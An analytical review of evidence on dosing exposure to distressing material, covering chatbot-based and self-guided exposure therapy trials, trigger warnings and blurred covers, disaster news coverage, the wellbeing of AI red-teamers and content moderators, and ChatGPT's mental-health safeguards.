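Completing a scene would work better as one of several conditions for moving up a level. Before a scene, the software could ask what the user expects to go wrong and how distressing the next level sounds. Afterwards, it could ask what happened and whether they did anything special to get through it, then check the next day for a delayed reaction. If the user had tested the prediction, felt well enough and was willing to go on, moving up would be reasonable even if the last distress rating was high. Nobody has tested this combination with a language model, but it would add only a few questions.

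### What happened in the VChatter study

Ten university students used VChatter for six days. All scored at least 60 on a standard social anxiety scale, high enough to suggest a disorder, but none had a clinical diagnosis. Every student spent two days at each level, so the study could not show whether the rule would stop someone who wasn't ready from moving up. The dose rose in both difficulty and length, with scenes going from about 10 minutes to 20 and then 30.

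Average scores improved on every measure. Social anxiety fell from 57.9 to 52.2 on a questionnaire for adolescents, and loneliness fell from 48.1 to 45.8. On a seven-point scale, students' ratings of how much they avoided social situations fell from 5.7 to 4.4. Fear and isolation also fell, but the size of each drop is unclear because their figures are swapped between the text and the table.

The study had no control group, so the improvement is hard to attribute to VChatter. The researchers had selected students with high scores, which tend to drift back towards the average anyway. The students had also volunteered, and an earlier survey of 36 people suggests that many anxious people would not volunteer. Respondents with the highest anxiety scores were less convinced that a virtual agent would help, and six people refused to take part in any form of social interaction.

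Eight of the ten students said they preferred the virtual scenes to dealing with real people. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that VChatter offers a safer form of exposure. But VChatter could also give people a new way to avoid company, which would maintain their anxiety. One student planned to use a technique from VChatter in a real restaurant, but the study did not record whether anyone later faced the situations they had practised.

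The main adviser on the design was a 28-year-old psychology expert with a certificate in mental health first aid, a course for the general public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one expert may have biased the therapist chatbot, but they accept some bias because human therapists have biases too. However, the chatbot's prompt would shape every user's treatment, whereas a therapist's biases affect only their own patients.

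### Models as assistants to clinicians

Clinicians who write about these tools generally want them used alongside a therapist. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Exposure Therapy* (Sherrill, Mattioli and colleagues, December 2025) offers guidelines for clinicians and patients dealing with anxiety and trauma-related disorders. The guidelines describe generative AI as an addition to clinical expertise, not a replacement for it. They cover the use of images, videos, scripts and conversational agents during and between sessions, and explain how a model can help draw up an exposure hierarchy.

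A model could quickly suggest 20 situations that a survivor of sexual assault might avoid. But it would be very unlikely to suggest looking at a Pepsi logo, which is on the sample list that Hopkins uses, unless the patient had already mentioned it. The patient would also have to rate how distressing each situation is. A model is therefore most useful for starting an exposure hierarchy, and the therapist still has to find out what is missing from it.

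The guidelines also encourage clinicians to share generated material and procedures. Sharing would save work and let more people check a script for mistakes. But, as with oVRcome's shared library, a clinician could not rely on one patient's distress rating to choose a dose for another.

Held, Stade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in posttraumatic stress disorder treatment*, present five uses of AI in treating PTSD. Two are tools for training therapists, a third rates how closely therapists follow a treatment protocol, and only the other two are therapy tools. The paper lists clinical oversight of such tools, bias and privacy as unsettled questions.

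Other projects divide the work in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025) describes Stanford's TherapyTrainer, which therapists use to practise written exposure therapy, in which patients write about a traumatic event under a therapist's guidance. The patients in these practice sessions are AI characters, so mistakes cannot retraumatise anyone. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* describes a tool for patients, which helps them question unhelpful beliefs rather than recount a memory.

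One attempt to simulate prolonged exposure suggests why researchers have held back. In *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, BN, Mattioli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write both sides of 500 therapy sessions for training and testing AI systems. Seven experienced therapists who read two of the transcripts found the patients' accounts detailed and emotionally engaging, but three called the sessions inappropriate and the other four called them only "somewhat appropriate". They rated the AI therapist's skill between novice and competent.

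The therapists wanted fewer interruptions and less repetition of prompts such as "take a deep breath", both of which can weaken an exposure. Newer models may well do better. However, BN and colleagues built the sessions so that distress peaks during the exposure and then gradually falls. A system trained on these sessions could wrongly learn to treat a fall in distress as the goal.

### Whether a model has led exposure to a real trauma

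As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have let a language model conduct imaginal exposure to a real traumatic memory without supervision, though one may already be under way. The closest published study, *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues, 2025), tested a treatment other than exposure therapy on healthy volunteers who had watched a distressing film.

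In this treatment, a person briefly recalls the worst moments of an event and then plays a falling-block game like Tetris, concentrating on how each piece could rotate and fit. The game is meant to compete with the visual memory and make it less likely to intrude later. In one experiment, 100 volunteers watched 11.5 minutes of clips that included deaths and serious injuries, then typed a few words about each of the moments they had found worst. Half played the game for 15 minutes, and the rest listened to a podcast about classical piano. Over the following week, the players recorded an average of 11.6 intrusive memories and the listeners 21.0.

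A GPT-4 chatbot explained most of the procedure. It asked participants to summarise each instruction and corrected them if they left something out. Before the film, it told them to immerse themselves and imagine the events happening to them or someone they cared about. The researchers did not use it for the recall step, where people were most likely to disclose something sensitive, so participants followed fixed on-screen instructions instead.

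Both groups had the AI guide, so the trial tested the game, not whether a chatbot can replace a human guide. Two human raters gave the chatbot's explanations an average of 4.0 out of 6, which counts as competent, and a review of the conversations found nothing harmful. These results are encouraging for using a chatbot to give instructions, but they don't show how it would respond to someone who began to relive an assault, because the researchers never tested this.

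*A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* tested the same treatment on health-care workers who had real traumatic memories and at least three intrusive memories a week, but a person guided them through one session before they could use it on their own.

The social anxiety studies are a poor guide to what would happen if a model wrote a script about a trauma. ImaginalExpoBot can add a smell or a facial expression to a script about next week's party without doing much harm, because the party hasn't happened yet. In a script about a past assault, an added detail could create a false memory, as a generated picture could, and the patient would hear that detail every day. A therapist could check the script with the patient before it was recorded, but a patient with memory gaps might not be able to tell which details were wrong.

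## Self-guided exposure programmes with fixed content

When a language model writes an exposure script for someone at home, no clinician is present and nobody has seen the content before. Older self-guided programmes also run without a clinician, but they give every user the same videos or writing exercises, all of which the designers can check in advance. Trials of these programmes therefore give some idea of what happens when only the clinician is missing.

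### oVRcome's two trials

Cameron Lacey led two six-week randomised trials comparing the oVRcome app, which uses filmed scenes, with a waiting list. The first, published in 2022, covered fears of flying, heights, needles, spiders and dogs. *A self-guided virtual reality solution for social anxiety* (Lacey, Frampton and Beaglehole, 2024) reports the second.

| | Specific phobias | Social anxiety |
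|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 126 | 126 |
| People who completed week 6 | 109 (87%) | 81 (64%) |
| Average improvement with the app | 20.5 points out of 40 | 35.7 points out of 144 |
| Average improvement on the waiting list | 12.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Effect size | 0.86 | 1.8 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The University of Otago announced a 75% reduction in phobia symptoms among people using the app, from 28 points to 7. But people on the waiting list improved by 12 points without it, so the app accounts for only about 8 of the 21 points.

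The social anxiety result is surprisingly large. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 168 trials and found an average effect of 0.72 for unguided social anxiety programmes. More than a third of Lacey's participants did not complete week 6, and those who stayed may have been the ones who were improving. (Lacey's paper gives a retention rate of 67.5%, which would be right for 81 people out of 120, but not for 81 out of 126.) *Self-guided VR therapy shows promise for managing social anxiety* (Setionago, 2025) reports that the benefits lasted until week 18, but people on the waiting list could start using the app after week 6, so there was no untreated comparison group by then.

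Participants in both trials rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app. *Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app* reports a more demanding test of another app, *Easy Heights*, in which 70 people with a fear of heights tried to climb a real lookout tower. After one hour with the app, its users did no better than a control group. After six more half-hour sessions at home, they did much better, with an effect size of 1.3. Self-guided exposure can evidently change behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, though in this case one session was not enough.

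People qualified for the oVRcome trials by their questionnaire scores. Both trials excluded anyone who scored above 19 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, or was already in treatment for the same problem. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *oVRcome*, a copy of the trial's registration, the social anxiety trial also excluded people who answered "nearly every day" to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Someone who had such thoughts on more than half of days could still take part. For the PHQ-9, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *oVRcome Self-guided Virtual Reality for Specific Phobias* lists only the limit on the total score. The ImaginalExpoBot study apparently had no separate rule about suicidal thoughts either.

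In the phobia trial, anyone who had a bad reaction could ask to speak to a clinical psychologist, and nobody withdrew because of an adverse event that the researchers linked to the app. In the social anxiety trial, some people had mild motion sickness. These results are reassuring, but only 63 people in the phobia trial had the app during the comparison. If a serious harm affected one user in 50, there would be about a 28% chance that none of those 63 people would experience it.

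### What the app does in place of a therapist

Wallace (2024), in *An Evaluation of oVRcome, a Low-Cost Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy App*, followed eight people with a fear of vomiting as they used it. The app starts with four modules on avoidance, slow breathing, unhelpful thoughts and mindfulness, and exposure begins in the fifth. Users set a goal, choose at least eight of 23 scenes, and order them from easiest to hardest. They learn to rate their anxiety and move to a harder scene once they feel comfortable with the current one. To pause or stop a scene, they look at a virtual button for three to five seconds.

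Waiting for comfort is a cautious rule, since people can benefit from exposure without calming down first. It may hold some users back unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable when nobody is there to notice if they have gone too far. The app also reminds users to relax during the scenes, which Hopkins would discourage as a possible form of avoidance.

One woman had a "big reaction" to one of the last scenes, took a few days off, then worked her way back up to it. The hierarchy and the stop button are meant to allow this.

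Another woman needed more help. Her phobia scores were at or near the maximum throughout the study, and early on she told Wallace she had had a bad few days. Wallace contacted Lacey, who met her within a week, and the woman decided to go through the app much more slowly. She never watched an exposure video, so exposure cannot have caused her difficulties. The screening did not predict them either, as she scored 7 on the PHQ-9, far below the cut-off of 19. A questionnaire that screens for severe depression may miss people who will struggle with exposure for other reasons.

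For the six people Wallace analysed, the average score on a questionnaire about fear of vomiting fell from 31.7 to 12.8 out of 56. It is unclear how much of this drop came from exposure. Wallace classed the effect as strong for two participants, but the app's log records neither of them watching any exposure videos. One had felt dizzy and sick within seconds of trying. The log may be incomplete, since another participant complained that the app was not recording progress properly, or the earlier modules may have caused much of the improvement.

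### PTSD programmes with a therapist, a peer or nobody

A phobia app can show every user the same spiders. An online PTSD programme can fix its instructions and exercises, but the memory comes from the user, so the designer knows only part of the content even when the programme is fixed.

Programmes that include a therapist have the best evidence. *Trauma-focused guided self-help interventions for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Siddaway, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues, 2022) pooled 17 trials and found an effect size of 0.81 on PTSD symptoms, mostly compared with waiting lists. *Therapist-assisted online psychological therapies differing in trauma focus for post-traumatic stress disorder* (Ehlers, Wild and colleagues, 2023), one of the larger trials since then, compared two online treatments in 217 people. One treatment worked on the trauma memory and what it meant to the patient, while the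 other taught ways of managing stress.

Both treatments included weekly phone calls of about 20 minutes for three months, then three monthly calls. Therapists could also read what patients typed into the programme and write notes beside it. Fewer than 10% of patients dropped out of either treatment. Patients who worked on the memory ended about five points lower than those in the other treatment on a PTSD questionnaire scored from 0 to 80, and the advantage was greater for people with high dissociation or symptoms of complex PTSD. Nobody reported a serious adverse event.

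Ehlers and colleagues still had a clinician interview every applicant to decide who could begin, and they excluded people with a history of psychosis, current substance dependence, borderline personality disorder or an acute risk of suicide. The treatment took less than half the therapist time of face-to-face therapy, but patients who dissociated had someone reading their work and phoning them every week.

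In *A pilot randomized controlled trial of online written exposure therapy*, 124 veterans with PTSD symptoms were assigned to four to eight online sessions of either writing about their trauma or recounting it aloud. Before and after the exposures, they chatted online with a peer coach, who needs less training than a therapist. Half of the veterans never started. The rest completed about five sessions on average and improved considerably, but the trial had no untreated comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway.

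The trial was designed to show that writing and speaking work equally well, but the result was inconclusive. The confidence interval for the difference between them included zero but also crossed the margin set in advance, so there may be no difference, or one method could be meaningfully better. Because both groups had coaches, the trial does not show whether veterans could have managed without them.

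*Renew*, an app owned by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, comes closest to offering exposure to a traumatic memory without a clinician. Users write or dictate an account of their worst trauma for at least 20 minutes, and build a hierarchy of situations they avoid. They rate their distress on the SUDS before and after each exercise. The app lists crisis services and awards points for completing activities, with the most for exposure.

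McLean, Davis and colleagues tested the app *Renew* with 93 veterans in *The Effects of an Exposure-Based Mobile App on Symptoms of Posttraumatic Stress* (2022). Over six weeks, scores on the same PTSD questionnaire fell by 6.1 points among those who had the app and 1.8 among those waiting for it. The difference was not statistically significant. When the waiting group got the app, their scores fell by 10.1 points. This result is more encouraging, but there was no comparison group for it.

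Many of the veterans did very little exposure. In the group that received encouraging messages from a research assistant, half spent 27 minutes or less on exposure in six weeks, barely enough for one writing exercise. A fault that crashed the section on avoided situations for part of the study probably contributed. In Davis, Miller and McLean (2024), *The Impact of User Engagement With Exposure Components on Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms*, veterans who spent longer on exposure and wrote more about their trauma improved more, while overall time in the app made almost no difference. Exposure may have helped them, or people who were already feeling better may have found it easier to write.

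Harrer and colleagues also found a larger average effect for guided PTSD programmes (0.67) than for unguided ones (0.19). But the unguided figure comes from only three comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.74, so unguided treatment could be slightly harmful, useless or about as good as guided treatment. Some programmes in each group may also have involved no work on the traumatic memory.

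### Testing guidance on its own

Comparing guided trials with unguided ones can mislead, because the patients and programmes differ too. Across eight disorders, Harrer and colleagues found that the lack of guidance reduced the effect by only 0.05. In two trials that offered the same depression programme with and without guidance, the effects differed by 0.27 and 0.48. Harrer and colleagues suggest that even the unguided patients had some human contact, such as the interview that confirmed their diagnosis.

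Two other depression trials found smaller differences. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* reports a benefit of 0.15. In *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*, guided patients did not improve significantly more than unguided patients, but fewer dropped out before the end of treatment (12.6% compared with 22.7%). *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, a review of programmes guided by non-clinicians, found that guided users did better than unguided ones.

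For depression, guidance seems to help modestly, partly by keeping people in treatment. It could matter more in trauma-memory work, where a guide may also need to recognise dissociation or decide that someone should pause.

The *Renew* trial provided much less support than that. The app notified the research assistant when a veteran earned points, and the assistant sent praise. After a week without progress, the assistant sent a nudge that ended, "Do you have time to focus on recovery today?" Veterans who got these messages did not use the app more or improve more than the others.

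An alert like this detects that someone has stopped, but not why. A veteran who was busy might welcome the reminder, but one who stopped because writing about the trauma left them unable to sleep might need a phone call from someone who would ask about it.

These programmes replace the therapist's other tasks as well, but the trials tested each set of controls as a package:

| Therapist's task | Replacement | What it can miss |
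|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can begin | Questionnaire cut-offs | Risks the questions don't cover, or that arise later |
| Preparing the patient | Lessons before the first exposure | Whether the user understood them |
| Choosing the next step | A hierarchy the user builds | A user who moves up too fast or never starts |
| Tracking distress | Ratings before and after an exercise | A peak in the middle |
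| Easing off | Pause and stop buttons | A user too detached to press them |
| Following up | Scheduled calls, messages or questionnaires | Trouble between contacts, or a user who doesn't reply |

None of the exposure trials described here compared a programme with and without its screening, pause button or distress ratings, so a designer who copied only the pause button could not assume it would keep people as safe as the full programme did.

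The ratings would show no change for a *Renew* user whose distress rose from 50 to 95 and fell back to 50 during the writing. McLean and colleagues also describe no rule for acting on the ratings. Users could see them on a graph, but someone who finished three exercises in a row at 95 would apparently have got the same prompts as someone who finished at 30.

### How researchers count harm

*Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* describes three kinds of negative effect in mental health treatment: symptoms get worse, new symptoms appear, or the patient fails to improve and loses time that could have gone to a better treatment. It says roughly 3–10% of psychotherapy patients get worse. Some worsening during self-guided exposure can be temporary, as it often is in therapist-led exposure, so researchers need to decide beforehand how large a change counts as harm and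 how long it has to last.

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found seven studies that claimed no adverse events but described worsening or new symptoms elsewhere in the same paper. Other researchers define adverse events very broadly. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious students, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. McLean and colleagues give no count of adverse events, although *Renew* asked people to write about the worst thing that had happened to them.

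The measured rate of worsening also depends on the threshold used. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports that after eight weeks, 27.6% of app users had some increase in depression, but only 7.9% had a clinically important one. Both figures were higher in the control group, so the app probably did not cause most of this worsening.

Wallace's participants answered a phobia questionnaire twice a week, and several had sharp rises in their scores that later went away. One participant's average score rose by as much as 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 before she started virtual exposure. A study that measured her only at the beginning and end would have recorded a gradual improvement.

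### People who stop

Missing follow-up data makes it hard to estimate how many people got worse during a trial. In the general app trial, researchers had follow-up data on harm for only 211 of the 523 people assigned to the app. Depression had clearly worsened in 19 of the 211, or 9%. The rate among all 523 would be 4% if none of the missing people got worse and 63% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone are not enough to determine where the true rate falls between them.

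An app can have a large average benefit even if many of its users get worse. Suppose, as an invented example based on the social anxiety trial, that 40 of 63 app users finish and improve by 35.7 points, while the other 23, more than a third, leave and get worse by 10 points. The average improvement across all 63 would still be 19 points, compared with 2.2 points on the waiting list, so the app would look like a clear success.

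Leaving a study is also different from stopping treatment. Someone may give up on an app in the first week and still fill in the final questionnaire, or finish the programme and ignore the researchers' emails. Outside trials, most people stop early. McLean and colleagues cite research in which only 1–5% of people were still using a typical mental health app after 30 days. Many of those who stopped probably lost interest. The exercises in online written exposure cannot have harmed the veterans who never started it, but those veterans also went without treatment.

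The more worrying case is someone who writes about an assault once, feels much worse, and deletes the app. As with single-session debriefing, they may have no planned follow-up. A therapist can ring a patient who misses an appointment, but an app without scheduled human contact may record only that the account is inactive.

### Volunteers and people who meet distressing content by chance

The people in these trials had looked for help with a particular fear or trauma. They read an explanation of the study, agreed to be distressed, and in oVRcome's case chose how strong the first scene would be. Researchers sent them questionnaires and, in some trials, phoned them. Someone who comes across a violent scene by chance has had none of this preparation and has no second session planned in which to learn that they can bear it.

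Screening makes the difference larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme harms 20% of the most vulnerable 5% of people and 1% of everyone else. A trial that excludes the vulnerable group will find a harm rate of about 1%. If the programme then opens to everybody, the rate rises to almost 2%, and just over half of those harmed come from the group the trial excluded. The real numbers could be better or worse, but a trial that excludes people at high risk cannot provide them.

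*Renew*'s trial is a partial exception because it had no exclusion criteria beyond the requirements for joining. Its participants were still veterans who had answered an advertisement, had a half-hour introduction by phone, and agreed to try exposure. Twenty-four of the 93 did not complete the questionnaires both before and after using the app, so Davis and colleagues could not include them in their analysis.

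A questionnaire at the start also records only how someone is doing that day. Stevens and colleagues describe a pregnant patient whose therapist paused treatment around the fourth session because of her hopelessness. An app that screened her only once, before her first exposure, could have missed this.

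## Content warnings and viewing limits outside therapy

News sites and social media platforms cannot build an exposure hierarchy for each person who might come across distressing material, so they usually show a warning instead. A warning could lower the dose if people used it to look away, or make the same dose easier to bear if they used it to prepare, but in experiments most people have done neither.

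### Warnings and distress

Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet pooled 12 studies of trigger warnings, which tell people that upcoming content may remind them of a past experience. Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a summary of their 2022 preprint, gives the effect sizes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* gives the number of studies behind each effect size.

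| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the content | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after the content | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious while they waited to see the material. If anxiety follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations means the average warned person was more anxious than about two-thirds of unwarned people. After seeing the material, the two groups felt about the same, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out anything more than a trivial average benefit.

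The published version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* reports mixed findings on avoidance. Warnings either made no difference or, in some circumstances, made people more likely to look at the material. This weakens the common objection that warnings encourage the avoidance that keeps PTSD going.

Most of the studies tested Western adults in a single session, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, an independent appraisal. Its reviewers, who study how young people discuss self-harm online, add that many young people want warnings. Warnings can also have purposes other than reducing anxiety. In Australia, for example, a notice that a programme shows someone who has died helps some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers observe a cultural prohibition.

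Content warnings do not seem to help trauma survivors more than other people. In *Helping or Harming?*, Jones, Bellet and McNally (2019) randomly assigned 451 survivors to read passages from world literature with or without warnings. The warnings did not help people who reported a PTSD diagnosis or had probable PTSD, even when a passage matched their own trauma. They also strengthened survivors' view of the trauma as central to their identity, which a therapist would usually not want. The researchers were unsure, however, whether warnings were harmful overall.

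*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* summarises an earlier experiment in which Kimble, Koide and Flack gave 123 students one of three differently worded warnings before a passage about physical and sexual assault. Students reported the most distress on the SUDS just after the passage and less two days later, whichever warning they had read. Those with provisional PTSD were more distressed at every point, probably because of symptoms they already had.

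### Whether people look away

People may overestimate how often they would heed a warning. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, and nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, saying they were curious. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The diaries may exaggerate how often people look, since people can easily forget a post they scrolled past.

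Some platforms also blur the picture until the viewer chooses to uncover it. In *A nervous wait* (2023), researchers gave 263 American adults a mock Instagram feed for five minutes, with a blurred cover and a warning over each negative picture. On average, participants uncovered 71% of these pictures. Just over half uncovered every one, so the rest must have uncovered about 39% on average. If participants would have looked at every picture in an ordinary feed, the covers lowered the dose for nearly half of them. However, anxiety did not rise significantly less in people who left some pictures covered.

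The warning covers also caused some anxiety on their own. In a second experiment, 203 people saw either 20 blurred covers with warnings or 20 plain grey ones, none of which they could remove. Anxiety rose modestly with the warning covers but stayed the same with the grey ones, even among people who assumed these hid something unpleasant. In a third experiment, 220 people saw the negative pictures. Half saw a warning cover first, and anxiety rose by about the same amount in both groups. A plain grey cover might therefore be a better way to hide a generated picture, although it would tell the viewer less about what was underneath.

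People with more symptoms of PTSD or depression had a stronger desire to uncover a blurred picture, according to Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023). But looking at a picture of a stranger's injury for a few seconds is unlikely to work as exposure therapy.

Some people do use covers as intended. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, one person described scrolling past covered posts to avoid a setback. A small group of such people could benefit even if the average effect is near zero. Participants also stressed that a warning had to mention self-harm or suicide specifically to work.

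### Warning people about generated content

Some experimental evidence supports specific warnings. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film containing physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group read a detailed warning about the content and how they might react, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw an age restriction. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, but over the next three days people who had read the vague warning recorded more intrusive memories than those who had read the detailed one.

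Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, conclude from two studies that warnings are "most beneficial" when they describe the content and the likely reactions. That conclusion seems too strong for the film study. The group that saw only an age restriction did not have extra intrusive memories either, so the detailed warning may only have avoided a harm that the vague one caused. The participants were also healthy, and people with PTSD might react differently.

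A film distributor can write a detailed warning because someone has watched the film. A warning that a generative system gives before producing a scene will tend to be vague, because the details don't exist yet. A developer could instead have the system finish the scene and keep it hidden while the user reads a description of it. This would be practical for a picture or short story, but much harder in a live conversation, where a warning given at the start may no longer fit after two hundred messages.

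Even an accurate description could miss a personal trigger such as Natalie's wooden chest. A warning is still worth showing before a violent scene because it gives people a choice. But a developer should not assume that it lowers the dose, or that someone who continues is ready for what comes next, since they may just be curious.

### Hours of disaster coverage

*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States, conducted two to four weeks after the April 2013 attack. Respondents reported their symptoms of acute stress and how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombings in the first week.

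People who spent more time following coverage of the bombings reported more stress. The average stress score was 43. People who followed the coverage for three to six hours a day scored about 6 points higher than those who followed it for less than an hour and a half, and people who followed it for six hours or more scored about 16 points higher. Direct exposure to the bombings was associated with an increase of only about 6 points.

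The researchers counted people as directly exposed if they or someone close to them had been at the site. Only about one in eight of this group, which made up 9.6% of respondents, had been at or near the bombings themselves, so the results don't show that watching the news was worse than being there. Most people coped well, as only 4.5% of the whole sample had high acute stress.

In Live Science's *Media More Stressful for Some Than Witnessing Boston Bombs (Op-Ed)*, Roxane Cohen Silver, one of the researchers, warns that the findings do not show the coverage caused the stress. People who were already distressed may have followed the news to cope. The researchers adjusted for mental health diagnoses and television habits recorded before the attack, and viewing was still associated with stress. But they could not rule out undiagnosed anxiety, or worry that began with the bombings themselves.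 Respondents also recalled their viewing and reported their stress in the same survey, so those who were still upset may have remembered watching more.

Later research suggests that news coverage and distress can each increase the other. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), a review, describes a cycle in which people who followed more coverage of one tragedy were more distressed afterwards, and then followed more coverage of the next. People who more often saw bloody images of the Boston bombings also had more symptoms of traumatic stress six months later, even after the researchers accounted for total hours of viewing.

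The tone of the reporting may matter too. Wormwood, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, tested 91 people from the Boston area up to three times around the first anniversary of the marathon bombing. Participants were more distressed, and startled more strongly at bursts of noise, when recent news about the marathon contained more negative words. A limit based only on hours would allow as much time for bloody images as for reports about rescuers.

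Heavy viewing probably adds to some people's distress, but these studies cannot show how much a time limit would help. The American Red Cross urged people in Boston to limit their viewing, and Holman and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the spread of stress, but their survey could not test that. A limit might even increase distress for someone following the news to find out whether a relative is safe.

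The findings may also apply less well to generated fiction, because the danger in Boston was real. In one experiment covered by the 2024 review, researchers presented the same gory photographs as either real or Hollywood fakes. Men in particular rated the pictures as less negative when told they were fake, while women rated them as equally negative either way. Labeling a scene as AI-generated may therefore help some viewers more than others. In Ulm, patients knew that the virtual scenes were artificial and still reacted strongly.

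### People who view disturbing material for work

Red-teamers test AI systems by posing as malicious users, trying to make a model produce harmful material and documenting the results. This means they have to seek out content that other people can avoid. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes testers who have had nightmares, intrusive thoughts, persistent guilt and symptoms of PTSD. Others have felt positive about the work, including those in an early Anthropic project.

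Pendse and colleagues argue that helping to create harmful material causes distress that watching it does not. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was virtual. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, but these were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. Where the task allows it, testing in text instead of speech or video might therefore lower the dose.

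Pendse and colleagues look for ways to protect testers in the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They suggest how testers might adapt these practices, but do not test whether the adapted practices work.

Some of these practices clearly lower the dose. Moderators told researchers that they shrink pictures, and that they mute videos because sound makes the material much more upsetting. Muting doesn't help someone testing a voice model, who has to hear the output. Blurring a picture or turning it grey should also lower the dose, as long as the worker can still judge what it shows without looking at the original.

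Time limits are harder to set. Some conflict journalists think of disturbing images as radiation and cut back when they notice signs of overexposure, such as drinking more, missing deadlines, crying easily or feeling sick. This is a form of titration, and because it relies on changes over days, it could catch delayed reactions like those seen in Ulm. But the worker has to notice the signs and be free to stop, which may be difficult for a contractor who needs the next project.

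Days away from the material may matter more than shorter shifts. *A nervous wait* cites a study in which journalists who saw graphic material more often had more symptoms of PTSD, depression and anxiety. Hours spent viewing it were related only to intrusive memories. Other research has linked both frequency and duration to stress symptoms, so a manager has reason to limit both.

Rotation lowers the dose only if the new task is less upsetting. A tester who moves from violent abuse to suicide instructions gets no rest. Pendse and colleagues take the idea of varied work from advice for social workers, where its main purpose is to prevent exhaustion from repetitive cases. Automation could make the work more intense, because people may be left with the strangest and most disturbing cases that software cannot handle.

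Debriefing takes place after exposure to distressing material. Actors who play disturbing characters use it to talk about how the role affected them, and they have separate routines for stepping out of character. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers could similarly use a different username for the work and meet regularly to discuss how it feels. Trials of debriefing after traumatic events tested a single session, not regular conversations like these. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but using mental health services was not significantly associated with lower distress. The most distressed workers may be the most likely to use those services, so this result doesn't show that the services failed.

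| Measure | Does it lower the dose? | Evidence on PTSD in the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Only if the person looks away | No benefit in Jones and colleagues' trial |
| Blurred cover | Only if the person leaves it on | People with more symptoms had a stronger desire to look |
| Smaller picture or no sound | Yes | No test in people with PTSD |
| Time limit or days off | Yes, if people keep to it | More viewing goes with more symptoms, but no trial of a limit |
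| Rotation | Only if the new task is less upsetting | No test in people with PTSD |
| Debriefing | No | No test in people with PTSD |

Smaller pictures and a mute button are easy to provide, and users can ignore them if they don't help. But designers should be careful about promising that these controls will protect someone with PTSD, who may react to a personal trigger even when it is small and silent.

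## Chatbots and companions: detecting distress, prompting breaks and ending conversations

Because a chatbot's user keeps writing back, software can look for signs of distress in what the person types and change the next reply. The editors of a news site can put a warning over a picture, but they don't see how anyone reacts to it. Chatbot companies have mostly used such detection to look for suicide risk, and have paid less attention to people who are not suicidal but have been badly upset by a generated story.

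### ChatGPT's safeguards

ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes many of the chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress, respond supportively and suggest professional help or a crisis line. When a conversation becomes sensitive, ChatGPT may switch it to a model that OpenAI considers safer. During long sessions, it reminds people to take a break. OpenAI does not say how long a session has to last before the reminder appears, or whether people stop when they see it.

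OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, included the example of a user who says they might kill themselves. The approved reply acknowledged the person's pain, suggested contacting someone they trust and gave crisis numbers. OpenAI rejected a bare referral to a therapist and a hotline, a reminder that life has much to offer, and a change of subject. By default, it wanted the model to "never change or quit the conversation" when discussing mental health. Developers could explicitly override this default, so a company building a companion app could have told the model to end such conversations.

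The 2025 edition's general rule on disturbing material prohibited extreme gore unless the context made it appropriate, as in news, history or fiction. A horror writer and a crash survivor who asked for the same scene would pass this test equally easily, because it depends on the purpose of the request, not the reader's reaction.

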